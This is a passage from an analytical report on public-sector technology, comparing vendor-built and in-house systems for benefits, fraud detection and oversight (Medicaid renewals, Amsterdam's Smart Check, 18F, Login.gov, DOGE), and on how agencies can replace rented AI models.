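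States must check eligibility at renewal for each person separately, because members of one family can have different income limits. According to *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023), a letter to states from the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the limit for adults in most states is 133% of the federal poverty line or lower, and the median state's limit for children is 255%. In a family at 200%, the child would normally qualify and the parent wouldn't. In 29 states the software checked the household as a unit. It failed the whole family, sent a form, and ended everyone's coverage if the form wasn't returned.

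For three years this did little harm, because pandemic rules barred states from removing people. After the checks resumed in April 2023, about 420,000 eligible people lost their insurance, and all of them had it back by January 2024, according to GAO's *Federal Oversight of State Eligibility Redeterminations Should Reflect Lessons Learned after COVID-19* (2024). The Georgetown Center for Children and Families (2023), a research centre, thought the fault had been a key cause of wrongful terminations for a decade. GAO noted that CMS had not detected that states were breaking the long-standing rules.

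It isn't clear how far the vendors were to blame. The consultancy Deloitte holds contracts worth at least $5 billion for these systems in 25 states, according to KFF Health News. But state officials and Deloitte turn policy into code together, and the same investigation, republished by the Texas Tribune, reported that it can be hard to know afterwards who was at fault. Either a shared vendor or a rule that many states misread would explain how one error got into so many states. Illinois officials told GAO that they hadn't understood the federal guidance to require a check on each person, and had their system programmed accordingly.

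The US Digital Service (USDS) says in *Individual/household determinations* that its staff first identified the defect while helping several states with their renewals. Luke Farrell, who worked on that effort, describes in *Lessons from Pandemic Medicaid Automation for Work Requirements* how a team of six visited states, walked through the renewal rules as the software applied them, and used data to find where eligible people were dropping out. Besides the household error, the team found software that multiplied quarterly income by 12 to get a yearly figure, which made people's incomes look three times as high as they were.

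CMS wrote to every state on 30 August and gave them two weeks to reply. Unlike the technologists, it could threaten to withhold extra pandemic funding. USDS also suggested a workaround for the vendors' code. Before each month's renewals, a state could run the faulty software on a copy of its data, list everyone it would wrongly cut off, and renew those people in advance. The state needed someone who could write a database query, but it didn't have to wait for a new version of the software.

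The team's wider work on automatic renewals has the best evidence of any intervention in this field. Farrell and four colleagues compared four states that had the team's help (South Carolina, New York, California and Wisconsin) with other states. Automatic renewals rose by 21.6 percentage points more in the four states, and refusals for missing paperwork fell by 8.3 points more. Hawaii's deputy Medicaid director credited the team with pressing the state's vendor, which made one change in two weeks. Farrell was evaluating work he had taken part in, and states that were lagging badly may have had more room to improve with or without the team's help, but the gains were large and came quickly.

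Caseworkers in one state suspected that a change to its Medicaid system had introduced errors, but the vendor dismissed their reports as anecdotes. Researchers working with the state, who also wrote about an advertising contract in Communications of the ACM, then queried the data, found a widespread pattern that only a bug could explain, and confirmed it with the agency.

The repairs also did not make these systems reliable. Michigan was the Digital Service's first pilot state. In 2026 WNYC's *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people* reported that, according to the attorney who got the decision overturned, the state had refused a woman insurance in 2025 because of an IT error. Deloitte has run that system since 2006 under contracts worth about $768 million.

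### Testing before the harm

Amsterdam wanted to use a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications its investigators should look into. The city's own staff worked on it and tested it for bias, and journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw later published a detailed account. The model used 15 characteristics and left out obvious ones such as nationality. It still wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch citizens, so the team reweighted the training data until the gap closed in tests.

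In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model wrongly flagging Dutch citizens and women more often. The model was also no better than caseworkers at finding cases worth investigating. The city dropped it after spending about €500,000.

In Rotterdam, by contrast, the consultancy Accenture built the first model for choosing which welfare recipients to investigate, and the city took over its development in 2018. The model used 315 characteristics, including gender, having children and command of Dutch. Rotterdam stopped using it in 2021, after the city's audit office had criticised it. Lighthouse Reports and Wired later obtained the model and its training data, and found that it gave higher risk scores to women, parents and people who spoke little Dutch.

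Rotterdam's own staff ran its model for about three of its four years, so insourcing alone didn't remove the bias. Counting Rotterdam as a vendor's failure and Amsterdam as an in-house success therefore overstates the case for governments. Unlike Rotterdam, Amsterdam tested its model on live applications before relying on it, and the politician in charge was willing to stop the project. A city could demand the same of a vendor if it had access to the model, which vendors often refuse.

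The US tax agency had no such test. It has long used software to choose which returns to audit, and it keeps the software's workings secret. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023), academic and government researchers with access to the agency's data, estimated that it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The agency doesn't record race, so they inferred it from names and neighbourhoods.

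Most of the gap arose among people claiming a tax credit for low-paid workers. The researchers found that its size depended heavily on which returns the agency chose to target. Selecting returns likely to contain an error in a credit, which the agency can check cheaply by post, produced a large racial gap. Selecting the returns with the most unpaid tax would have produced a much smaller gap, or even reversed it. Neither option mentions race, and either could look like a technical detail. The agency's commissioner confirmed the disparity a few months later and promised changes. The audits studied were of 2014 tax returns, so the disparity had existed for years in an agency that employed many statisticians but had not assigned any of them to look for it.

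The UK's Department for Work and Pensions did check the machine-learning model it uses to flag suspicious requests for advances, which are loans that tide people over until their first Universal Credit payment. An internal analysis in February 2024 found statistically significant differences in how the model treated people by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The analysis didn't cover race or sex. The public learned of it that December, when the Guardian reported it. The Public Law Project, a charity, had obtained the document under freedom of information law. The department kept the model, saying it had no immediate concerns about discrimination because a member of staff always made the final decision.

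That defence may be right. Flagging some groups more often than others does limited harm if officials clear honest people quickly. But Michigan's investigators are a reason to doubt it, and the department had blacked out the details that would let outsiders check which groups fared worse. Amsterdam and the department could both measure bias, but Amsterdam dropped its system while the department kept using its own.

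### Setting the cases side by side

The number of people harmed is the most obvious basis for a comparison, and a poor one:

| System | Software | People harmed | How long it went on |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | Vendor | about 40,000 wrongly accused | 22 months |
| Horizon | Vendor | more than 10,000 seeking redress | about 16 years of prosecutions |
| Medicaid renewals | Mostly vendors | about 420,000 lost insurance in 2023 | 5 months, perhaps a decade before |
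| Robodebt | Government | about 433,000 | over 4 years |
| Idaho budgets | Government | about 4,000 | about 5 years to the ruling |
| Dutch benefits | Government | more than 40,000 parents | about 7 years for the model |

Each group adds up to a little over 470,000 people, which is a coincidence. Without the Medicaid error, the vendors' total would be about 50,000, and without Robodebt the governments' total would be even lower. The figures mostly reflect how many people each programme served. The harms also differed in severity, since most families in the Medicaid case got their insurance back within months, while some subpostmasters went to prison.

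Other features of the cases explain more than the identity of the builder:

| System | Warning from inside | Who forced the change |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | The agency's policy lawyer | The agency's staff, then the US Department of Labor |
| Horizon | Fujitsu's engineers knew of bugs | Subpostmasters, in the High Court |
| Medicaid renewals | None known | US Digital Service and CMS |
| Robodebt | Government lawyers | Benefit recipients, in the Federal Court |
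| Idaho budgets | None known | Care recipients, in federal court |
| Dutch benefits | The tax authority's lawyer | Journalists, members of parliament, parents' lawyers |

Most of these systems broke the law, and somebody who compared the software with the statute could have seen that. Good programmers don't help much if the rule they are coding is unlawful, and they may not know that it is. In three of the six cases, a lawyer inside government objected. For automated decisions about benefits, an agency may get more protection from having a lawyer and an engineer work together than from moving the work in-house.

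Those objections failed because managers didn't act on them. Employing more technologists would usefully add people who can warn of problems, but in Michigan, Canberra and The Hague somebody had already done so. Moffett-Massey eventually listened to her staff, and MiDAS's automatic findings ended sooner than any other long-running fault in the table. An agency's own staff can reach the director more easily than a contractor's can, which modestly favours in-house work.

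Formal appeal rights existed in nearly every case. In Michigan, a claimant could ask the agency to reconsider, then appeal to an administrative judge, an appeals commission and finally a court. The Sixth Circuit relied partly on those steps when it granted two officials immunity in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). Yet only about 5,000 of nearly 68,000 fraud cases, or 7%, led to an appeal, and the state later reversed 70% of the rest. Some people missed the notices because they had moved or had stopped checking an online account they no longer needed. Those who did appeal faced a backlog of all kinds of case, which peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17 (2016). An appeal also corrects only one person's result, as Australia's tribunals found, while the software keeps producing the same error.

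Outside scrutiny comes closest to being a common factor in these cases. In every one, someone outside the body running the system had to press for the change or keep it in place. This includes the Medicaid error, which federal technologists found in state systems. The strongest evidence for hiring technologists therefore concerns people who could inspect other agencies' systems and had a regulator's backing.

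Who built the system still affected how easily people could establish the facts and how quickly governments could make repairs. A vendor's control of the evidence made Horizon far harder to challenge, though Idaho obstructed its citizens without a vendor's help. States needed their suppliers to change the renewal software, and KFF Health News found that such fixes can take months. Robodebt's owners could have changed it quickly but chose not to for four years.

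### Failures that nobody investigated

A list of scandals includes only systems whose serious failures were discovered. We can't tell from it whether vendors' systems fail more often without knowing how many systems of each kind were running, and the registers are too incomplete to show that. If vendors built 80% of benefit systems and half of those involved in scandals, their record would be better than governments'. If they built only 20% of benefit systems and still half of those involved in scandals, it would be worse.

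The chance that faults are discovered probably differs too. People can often get a government's own documents through courts and freedom of information laws, while a company can claim trade secrecy, so faults in vendors' systems may stay hidden for longer. But a vendor's failure can attract more attention, because officials can blame the company and journalists can report the contract's total cost. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

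Some harms are also easier to notice than others. People falsely accused of fraud get a bill, and lawyers and eventually reporters get involved, but someone wrongly denied a benefit by a system may assume the decision was correct. The Medicaid error may have gone on for ten years in 29 states before anyone identified it. It came to light only because the end of the pandemic rules sent tens of millions of people through the software within about a year.

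Five of the six systems applied fixed rules or formulas, so they are a weak guide to machine learning, where faults are harder to find by reading the code. The sixth, the Dutch model, did use machine learning, but it is also the only one whose effect nobody could separate from other causes.

Successes are largely missing from the evidence. Amsterdam's failed experiment is well known because the city let journalists examine the model and the results. A city that quietly tested a model and dropped it, or bought a good one and used it carefully, would leave almost no record.

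## Who checks the work of in-house technical teams?

A serious objection to in-house capacity is that a skilled team may be the only people who understand what they have built, which leaves them judging their own work. Amsterdam's staff tested their own fraud model, and the city dropped it because it didn't work. If they had hidden the result, hardly anybody else at city hall could have caught them.

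Vendors are in some ways easier to discipline than in-house teams. A government can sue a company, put audit rights in the contract, or take the work elsewhere when the contract ends. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly bills the US government for something it didn't deliver can owe three times the government's losses. A federal agency can't use that law against another federal agency or its own engineers.

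*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes a "capability-accountability trap" in which governments need experts to deal with complicated technology, but courts, legislators and the public then struggle to follow what the experts do. It traces the problem back to the American railway regulators of 1887. If the trap applies to technology teams, their worst failures should be the ones that outsiders lacked the expertise to see, but that was mostly not what happened in three American cases.

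### 18F's money and its security

In December 2015, after several senior GSA officials complained about 18F, GSA's inspector general began to investigate it. An inspector general is an agency's internal watchdog, who also reports to Congress. 18F was supposed to recover all its costs from the agencies it worked for. According to the GSA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of 18F* (2016), it never came close:

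| Fiscal year | Spent | Earned | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $8.65m | $0 | $8.65m |
| 2015 | $31.76m | $22.26m | $9.50m |
| 2016, first nine months | $41.33m | $27.82m | $13.52m |

Managers had forecast $84 million of revenue for 2016. The official responsible for the fund that paid 18F's bills advised at least three times that it pause hiring, but 18F grew from 33 staff to 201 in two years. Its director of operations wrote to colleagues that "there are some of us that don't give rip about the losses".

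The inspector general also found that staff spent 48% of their time on work that 18F could bill for. This was only slightly below the 50% to 53% that 18F's own financial model assumed, and the rest of their time included leave and training. Billing for 53% would have raised 18F's income by about a tenth, but in 2016 it needed nearly 50% more income to cover its costs. GSA's leaders replied that they often funded new programmes that lost money at first. This is a fair defence of a start-up, although within a few months 18F had moved its break-even date from 2019 to 2020.

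18F's handling of client agreements is harder to defend. In half of the 202 agreements the inspector general reviewed, the period of work began before everyone had signed. GSA's lawyers told 18F at least 22 times in two years not to work without a signed agreement. 18F explained that signing took 35 to 65 days and clients needed help sooner. A private company has a strong reason to wait for a contract because it may never get paid without one, but 18F's losses fell on a GSA fund with a balance of $1.29 billion.

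The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of 18F’s Information Technology Security Compliance* (2017) found that 18F had never submitted 100 of its 116 software products to GSA's IT office for approval. None of the 18 information systems the inspectors checked had proper authorisation for the whole period under review. 18F had proposed a lighter security process for systems that held only public data, and used it without approval from GSA's chief information officer. When 18F's director of infrastructure became dissatisfied with the security officers GSA had assigned to the team, he appointed himself to the role.

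Some of these breaches were minor. The unapproved software included a website monitor and a tool for managing social media, and 18F reasonably argued that a full security review of a public dataset was wasteful. But in October 2015 its staff linked the messaging service Slack to their Google Drives in a way that exposed files for five months. After the inspector general warned about this, 18F's leaders wrote on its blog that they had investigated fully and that, to their knowledge, nobody had shared sensitive information inappropriately. GSA's IT office then did its own review and found that the link had exposed personal information to unauthorised users. Nearly nine months after publishing the blog post, 18F still hadn't corrected it.

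GSA accepted all 13 recommendations in the two reports. It also had to respond to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures from federal whistleblowers. GSA concluded in that response that its funding of 18F was lawful, but that the leaders of 18F's parent unit had committed "gross mismanagement". By the end of February 2017, 18F had submitted the first items in GSA's *18F Corrective Action Plan*, including new timekeeping procedures. The checks worked, but only after two years of losses and only because people inside GSA complained.

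The inspectors compared dates on agreements with timesheets, and a list of software with a list of approvals, and didn't need to read any of 18F's code. GSA's IT office could have checked the software against the approvals itself at any time. The chief information officer acknowledged that he should have reviewed the $24.8 million of technology that 18F bought without his approval.

### Login.gov

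Login.gov, which the same part of GSA runs, lets people use one account for many federal services. The National Institute of Standards and Technology sets standards for how carefully such a service must check people's identities. To meet the level that many agencies wanted, a service had to compare the person with their identity document, for instance by matching a selfie to a driving licence.

Login.gov made no such comparison, but GSA staff told other agencies that it met the standard. GSA's own lawyers reported possible misconduct, and the inspector general opened an evaluation in April 2022. According to the GSA Office of Inspector General's *GSA Misled Customers on Login.gov’s Compliance with Digital Identity Standards*, published in March 2023, GSA knew the service fell short. GSA billed client agencies more than $10 million for services that included the substandard checks.

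A company that did this might have faced a False Claims Act case, whereas GSA faced a critical report and a congressional hearing. Biometric Update's *GSA defends Login.gov fraud protections, still considering biometrics* reported that none of the staff whom the inspector general identified as misleading customers still worked there. A later GAO review found that 12 agencies still named the missed standard as a problem with Login.gov. GSA has since taken up face matching, which its *AI strategies and compliance plan* (2025) lists as a high-impact use of AI.

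Login.gov's clients relied on the provider's claims, as did the cities that bought AI from vendors. Any client agency could have asked whether the service compared faces with documents, but an agency buying from another agency may assume that someone has already checked.

ID.me, a private company that verifies identities for government agencies, was no more honest. It had said that it compared a user's selfie only with that user's own documents, but in January 2022 its chief executive admitted that it also searched for the face among those of other users.

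### DOGE

18F broke its own agency's rules, whereas the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had a presidential order that told agencies to give it prompt access to all their unclassified records and systems. DOGE's engineers also had political backing that no earlier digital service team had received. Its main purpose was to cut spending, so it is a poor guide to how an ordinary team behaves, but it does help show what happens when nobody can refuse a technical team.

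The Treasury gave its DOGE team broad access to three systems that process federal payments. According to GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), the bureau that runs those systems had not fully applied its security controls to the team. One member failed to protect information properly. FedScoop reported that nobody told a departing member which data-protection duties would still apply. GAO made six recommendations, and by September the bureau had carried out none of them.

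GAO agreed to do that audit in February 2025, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2026), and published it in April 2026, a year after the period it covered. An audit that takes this long can help an agency fix problems, but it comes too late to prevent them.

A second audit, in which GAO spent 18 months examining DOGE's access at six agencies, produced much less information. *DOGE* (GAO, 2026) reported that teams at four of the agencies had been able to use more than 23 systems, but GAO couldn't determine what they could do in them. At the Department of Education, two of the six team members had access, but the department wouldn't give details. The Small Business Administration and Veterans Affairs didn't answer GAO's questions about access. The general counsel of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration disputed GAO's authority to audit at the request of a committee's senior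 minority member. Other agencies cited lawsuits. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (Bracken, 2026) quotes GAO's reply that it had "routinely obtained this kind of information" from agencies before.

Some findings favoured DOGE. GAO found no evidence that its staff had entered the National Labor Relations Board's personnel systems between April and July 2025. But a whistleblower at the board had complained about access in March, before the period GAO examined.

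#### The courts

Judges acted faster than auditors. In February 2025 a federal judge in New York temporarily barred DOGE staff from the Treasury's payment systems, and in March a judge in Maryland restricted their access to Social Security records. In June the Supreme Court lifted the Maryland restriction while the case continued.

Even so, that case led the government to correct its statements to the Maryland court in January 2026. It disclosed that DOGE staff at Social Security had shared data through an outside server the agency hadn't approved, and that it couldn't tell exactly what they had shared. By August 2026, another case, in Washington, had reached the stage where the parties must exchange evidence, according to Crosscheck's *DOGE's Federal Data Dragnet* (2026).

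Hager (2025) reported in *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* that DOGE members had moved into permanent jobs at the Social Security Administration, including the top technology posts. In August 2025 Charles Borges, the agency's chief data officer, alleged in a whistleblower complaint that DOGE staff had copied a database covering nearly everybody with a Social Security number to a cloud system without independent oversight. The agency said it knew of no breach. Even if that was right, the chief information officer who approved the plan and accepted the risk had himself come from DOGE, so a member of the team had decided whether the team's own plan was safe.

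#### Veterans' contracts

DOGE also used AI to look for contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The tool flagged more than 2,000 as "munchable", and experts found that it had misread dollar amounts, according to Particle.news' *VA Charts New AI Course After Error-Prone Contract-Review System Kills Essentials*. Sahil Lavingia, the engineer who wrote the tool, told ProPublica in 2025 that he would never recommend simply acting on its results.

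Department staff reviewed the list and seem to have rejected most of it. The department's inspector general examined 2,210 contract actions and found that 435 of them, worth about $1.1 billion, ended in termination (Mordowanec, 2026, *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*). The department had at first reported $120.9 billion (Oliverio, 2026, *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*). It isn't clear how many of the 2,210 came from the AI tool, so nobody can calculate its error rate from these figures.

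The VA's staff reviews of contracts hardly amounted to a working human check. *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* (Heckman, 2026) reported that the inspector general found the reviews rushed but the terminations generally within the rules. Those rules let the government end a contract "for convenience" whenever it decides that doing so is in its interest, so an audit of compliance can't show whether the department cancelled contracts it needed.

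DOGE's account of its own results was poor too. It claimed more than $61 billion in savings from 13,476 contracts that it listed as terminated, according to Defense News (2026). It claimed $1.76 billion for one military health contract even though it had agreed to leave that contract alone and the government never ended it. GAO found no sign that DOGE ever removed the claim.

### What each check needs

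The usual remedies all existed in some form in these cases, and each depended on something that was missing:

| Check | What it needs | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers separate from builders | A different boss and the power to stop a launch | 18F's infrastructure director made himself security officer |
| Independent evaluation | Access to the system and a standard to test it against | Login.gov's clients relied on GSA's word |
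| Public records | Fixed questions, and consequences for leaving them blank | OMB dropped the inventory's question about source code |
| Inspectors general | Protection from dismissal | President Trump fired about 17 in January 2025 |
| Courts | Somebody with the right to sue, and years to spare | The Supreme Court let DOGE keep its access during the case |
| Outside auditors | Records, and staff who can interpret them | Agencies withheld records from GAO |

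GSA now has stricter rules for AI than it had for 18F. A committee reviews every request to use AI, and before launching a high-impact use, a team must submit an impact statement, a plan for independent evaluation and results from real-world tests. But the chief AI officer, whose job includes spreading AI through the agency, chairs the committee. The plan also doesn't specify who counts as independent. A team in another agency, or a university, would have less to lose from a bad result than colleagues at GSA.

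Caputo proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each AI system used in official decisions, recording its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. An update that in effect changed the rule the system applies would trigger a new public process. Judges would defer to an agency that had audited the system to a set standard, rather than assess the technology themselves. This would spare courts a job they do badly, and an agency could reuse one audit across thousands of cases. It would also give the auditor more influence than anyone else in the process. If agencies could choose a friendly auditor or use the team that built the system, judges would be deferring to an audit that wasn't independent.

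Inspectors general have the best record in these cases, since they uncovered the problems at 18F and documented those at Login.gov. Ochoa (2023), then GSA's inspector general, told Congress in *The Technical and Operational Capabilities of Login.gov* that inspectors general work inside the agencies they investigate. This gets them complaints and documents that outsiders would miss, but it leaves them exposed to dismissal. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the president had broken the law when he fired the inspectors general, but she did not reinstate them. One of those fired had led the office that later audited the veterans' contracts.

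### Auditors who can test a model

In October 2026 GAO published its plan for 2027 to 2032. *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* (Will, 2026) reports that GAO wants to hire faster in AI, data science and cybersecurity, and to assess how agencies use and oversee AI. The plan is welcome, but GAO recruits from the same pool as the agencies it audits, and many people have already left its own IT unit.

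The Netherlands Court of Audit has gone further by testing systems as well as reading paperwork about them. In 2022 it checked nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies against a fixed list of requirements in areas such as bias, data protection and control over suppliers. Three met the requirements and six didn't. The auditors chose the small sample themselves, so its failure rate doesn't represent the whole government. But the audit assessed software from in-house teams and vendors in the same way, which no American audit has done.

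The inspector general at Veterans Affairs uses Microsoft's Copilot Chat to go through interview transcripts and documents from hospital inspections (Graham, 2026, *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*). The tool may save inspectors time, but it doesn't provide technical staff who can test a fraud model.

More experts would have helped very little at 18F, where the evidence was in timesheets and signatures. At Login.gov, one well-informed question would have been enough. In the second DOGE audit, GAO had people who knew what to ask for but didn't get it. GAO can sue an agency for records, but a judge dismissed the suit it brought against Vice President Cheney in 2002. GAO also has only an acting head, and the president nominates the permanent one.

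Expertise matters more for the last systems in the previous section, since nobody could have found the bias in Amsterdam's model or in the American tax audits by comparing dates. Caputo's trap describes those systems better than it describes 18F or DOGE, where outsiders could have understood what was happening if somebody had shown them.

### Would a vendor have been easier to control?

Defenders of in-house capacity reply that these cases show a need for outside checks but don't show that governments should outsource. This is mostly right for 18F and Login.gov. The advantages of a vendor exist only if the government uses them, and Houston's school district and the Post Office mostly didn't. A government with no engineers will also struggle to assemble the technical evidence needed to sue a supplier.

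Government teams are in one way easier to investigate than vendors, because the government owns their records, which aren't trade secrets. GSA's inspector general could read and quote 18F's emails, timesheets and chat logs without GSA having to negotiate access. By contrast, agencies reported in 2024 that they couldn't see the source code of many of their high-risk AI systems.

The objection still partly holds for sanctions. Nobody paid damages over Login.gov, and a public fund covered 18F's losses. Robodebt and Idaho's budget formula also lasted for years before a court stopped them. A government could narrow this gap by giving client agencies a right to refunds from in-house suppliers and letting them buy elsewhere.

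The reply is weakest in the case of DOGE. A contractor can access only what its contract covers, and no company could have demanded access to every unclassified system in the government. But DOGE's power came from the president, who could have given a contractor similar instructions, and nothing suggests that an agency with fewer engineers would have found it easier to refuse. The agencies with the strongest formal controls also gave in.

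DOGE also took over the US Digital Service, an office that reformers had built. Less than two years earlier, its engineers had found the Medicaid error by looking inside state systems. States had invited them in for a stated purpose and could have asked them to leave. A central team's access probably needs to be limited in this way by law, because the next president can end a practice that rests only on custom.

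## Does in-house capacity still help when the AI model is rented?

Idaho's health department owned every part of its budget formula, so a court could order it to hand over the whole formula. Government teams that build AI tools today rarely own the whole system. They may write the interface that staff use, but a company usually owns the model that produces the answers, and the model often runs on another company's computers.

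A modern tool of this kind has four layers:

| Layer | What it does | Usual owner | What a public team could own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and cloud | Runs everything else | Amazon, Microsoft or Google | Its own servers, if it can afford them |
| General-purpose model | Turns a request into text or code | OpenAI, Google or Anthropic | A copy of an open-weight model |
| Application | Gives staff a screen, finds documents, controls access | The agency or a contractor | All of it |
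| Data and tests | Supplies case files and shows whether answers are right | The agency | All of it |

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anybody can download and run it. Companies produced almost 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% a year before, according to a Stanford count cited by GAO. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have 88% of the market for models that businesses reach over the internet.

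"Built in-house" therefore often means that staff built the top two layers. The UK's Incubator for AI, a team of government engineers set up in the Cabinet Office in late 2023, is an example. Its Consult tool sorts replies to public consultations into themes, Minute writes up meetings, and Extract turns old planning documents into usable data. Extract uses Google's Gemini model. The Guardian reported in 2025 that the wider set of tools, called Humphrey, ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which the government bought through its existing cloud contracts. The government said that writing up an hour-long meeting cost less than 50p.

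At that price the model is a trivial expense, and most of the government's spending goes on the engineers' work on the other layers. The government owns that work and can change it, but it can't inspect how Gemini reads a planning map. If Google withdrew the model, Extract would stop working until the team had switched to another model and checked the results.

The Incubator's place in government has also been unstable. It moved from the Cabinet Office to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology after the 2024 election, according to the department's *GDS response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee Call for Evidence*. It then merged into an enlarged Government Digital Service, and by October 2026 the government had abolished the department.

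### A dollar per agency

In spring 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to concentrate their buying in the General Services Administration (GSA) and to prefer commercial products. GSA responded with OneGov, a programme that negotiates one deal with a supplier for the whole government. In August 2025 GSA announced three such deals for AI. OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise for a year at $1 per agency, Anthropic offered Claude at the same price, and Google offered Gemini at 47 cents per agency through 2026.

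OneGov corrects a fault in how governments buy software, the same fault that cost British departments their discount on Google products. But the $1 price is promotional and a poor guide to what the service will cost once an agency's staff rely on it. At a hypothetical $20 per person per month, an agency with 10,000 users would pay $2.4 million a year. By then its employees would have habits, saved work and perhaps procedures built around one product.

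Agencies can also make deals like these without first specifying what they need. GAO found that companies sometimes brought AI to agencies that had set no requirements for it. An agency that hasn't decided what a chatbot is for will struggle to test whether it works. M-25-22's advice on testing and on terms for changing suppliers is also easy to neglect when the product is almost free.

### The order to drop Claude

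On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Government Executive reported that the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had six months to phase the products out. The General Services Administration (GSA) ended Anthropic's OneGov deal and removed Claude from USAi, its service for federal employees.

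The State Department had built an internal chatbot, StateChat, that ran on Claude. Reuters reported in early March that the department had already moved it to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The department kept its application and replaced the model within days, which reformers could fairly call a success. But GPT-4.1 was nearly a year old, and a few days is little time to find out whether it answers diplomats' questions as well as Claude did.

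Claude was fairly easy to remove from the civilian agencies. Government Executive counted 25 uses of it among the 3,611 entries on OMB's 2025 list, mostly at the Departments of State and Health and Human Services. Microsoft's Copilot had 102. An order against Microsoft would have been far more disruptive than those figures suggest, because Copilot is built into the office software that most agencies use for other work.

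The list exempts the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, where the dependence was harder to undo. Some of that dependence came through other suppliers. Palantir, a data-analysis company, had built Claude into software it supplies to the military, and Fortune (2026) reported that the dispute affected Palantir, which was not a party to it. An agency can't plan to replace a model it doesn't know it is using, so its staff need a record of the models inside every product it buys.

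Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California suspended the order while the case continued, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate Pentagon decision that labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The suspension did not require agencies to buy Anthropic's product, so those that had already switched did not have to go back. OMB's 2026 inventory should show how many of the 25 uses continued.

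The threat in this case was an order from the president, which engineers at the State Department could not have prevented. Their skill affected only how much work the order caused.

### Making a model replaceable

An application can send its requests to an AI model through intermediary software, usually called a gateway, in a format that the agency has chosen. The gateway translates each request into the format that OpenAI or Google expects, adds the agency's credentials, passes it on, records the exchange and returns the reply. An engineer can then switch suppliers by changing a setting in the gateway, without modifying the applications. The gateway can also send the same request to two models, so that staff can compare a candidate with the current one on real work before relying on it.

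This solves the easier part of switching models, which is connecting to the new one. The written instructions that an application sends with each request have usually been adjusted over months to suit one model and may work worse with the next. If a company has customised its own model for an agency, the agency usually can't take that version with it when it leaves.

Document search can also tie an agency to a supplier. Many search tools use a model to convert each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Lists from different companies' models can't be compared, so an agency that changes this model has to convert its whole library again. That takes some computing time if the agency has kept the original documents in an open format, and may be impossible if the only copy is inside the supplier's product. Charges for moving data out can add to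 the cost. A former deputy chief information officer of the British government lists these charges among the ties to big cloud companies in City AM's *Forget Palantir, Microsoft is the government’s real tech problem*.

Keeping the files may not be enough. In *Owned AI*, Zinner (2026) imagines a policy team that keeps every finished document after a contract ends but loses the record of which sources it relied on, which suggestions reviewers rejected and who approved the result, because these were only in the supplier's chat history. The scenario is invented, and Zinner's evidence comes from his own organisation's exercises. But the loss is plausible, and an agency can easily avoid it by keeping those records in its own systems.

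#### Testing the replacement

An agency also needs its own test questions, with answers that caseworkers have checked. Suppose a benefits office has 400 of them. The old model answers 368 correctly (92%) and the new one 360 (90%), and the results overlap like this:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 348 | 20 |
| Old model wrong | 12 | 20 |

Only the 32 questions that one model got right and the other got wrong can show which is better. If the models were equally good, each of those questions would be like a coin toss, and the gap between the two counts would typically be about √32, or 5.7. The actual gap is 20 − 12 = 8. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five, so the office has no strong reason to think the new model is worse overall.

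It should still read the 20 new mistakes. If they are scattered, it can probably switch. If 15 of them concern disability appeals, it has found a fault that the average did not show, and it could keep the old model for those questions and have the gateway send the rest to the new one. A programmer can run the test, but only someone who knows the benefit rules can write the questions or notice the pattern.

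Test sets are hard to build for the same reason. The team behind SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages funded by Singapore's government, found no good tests for Lao or Khmer and had to create its own. Lu and colleagues report that adapting test material to a country takes a lot of human expertise. Using another model to mark the answers is circular, since somebody must first show that that model understands Khmer.

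### What British MPs wanted to end

A gateway can switch only between models the agency can rent. British MPs have worried mainly about what happens if several American suppliers become unavailable or too expensive at once.

In *Rewiring the state*, published in June 2026, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded that the public sector depended on a few large suppliers, such as Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business AWS, and that the government seemed "worryingly comfortable with this". The committee was most worried about Palantir, which runs the Federated Data Platform that brings together data from NHS hospitals in England. It wanted the government to use a break clause to leave that contract and replace Palantir with an in-house system or a British supplier (UK Parliament, *MPs warn that Palantir's increasing presence in the UK public sector*, 2026). The clause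 falls due in February 2027, and the committee asked for a fully costed exit plan by the end of 2026 (Computer Weekly, *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*).

The MPs said they objected because they wanted the government to stay free to choose, not because of ideology or the quality of Palantir's products, according to Nation.Cymru's *MPs warn Palantir’s role in public services is ‘unacceptable point of weakness’*. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, argues in Civil Service World's *The government's overreliance on firms like Palantir is undermining its vision* that Palantir can be replaced because several companies sell this kind of software. If she is right, leaving should be affordable, and a costed plan would test that.

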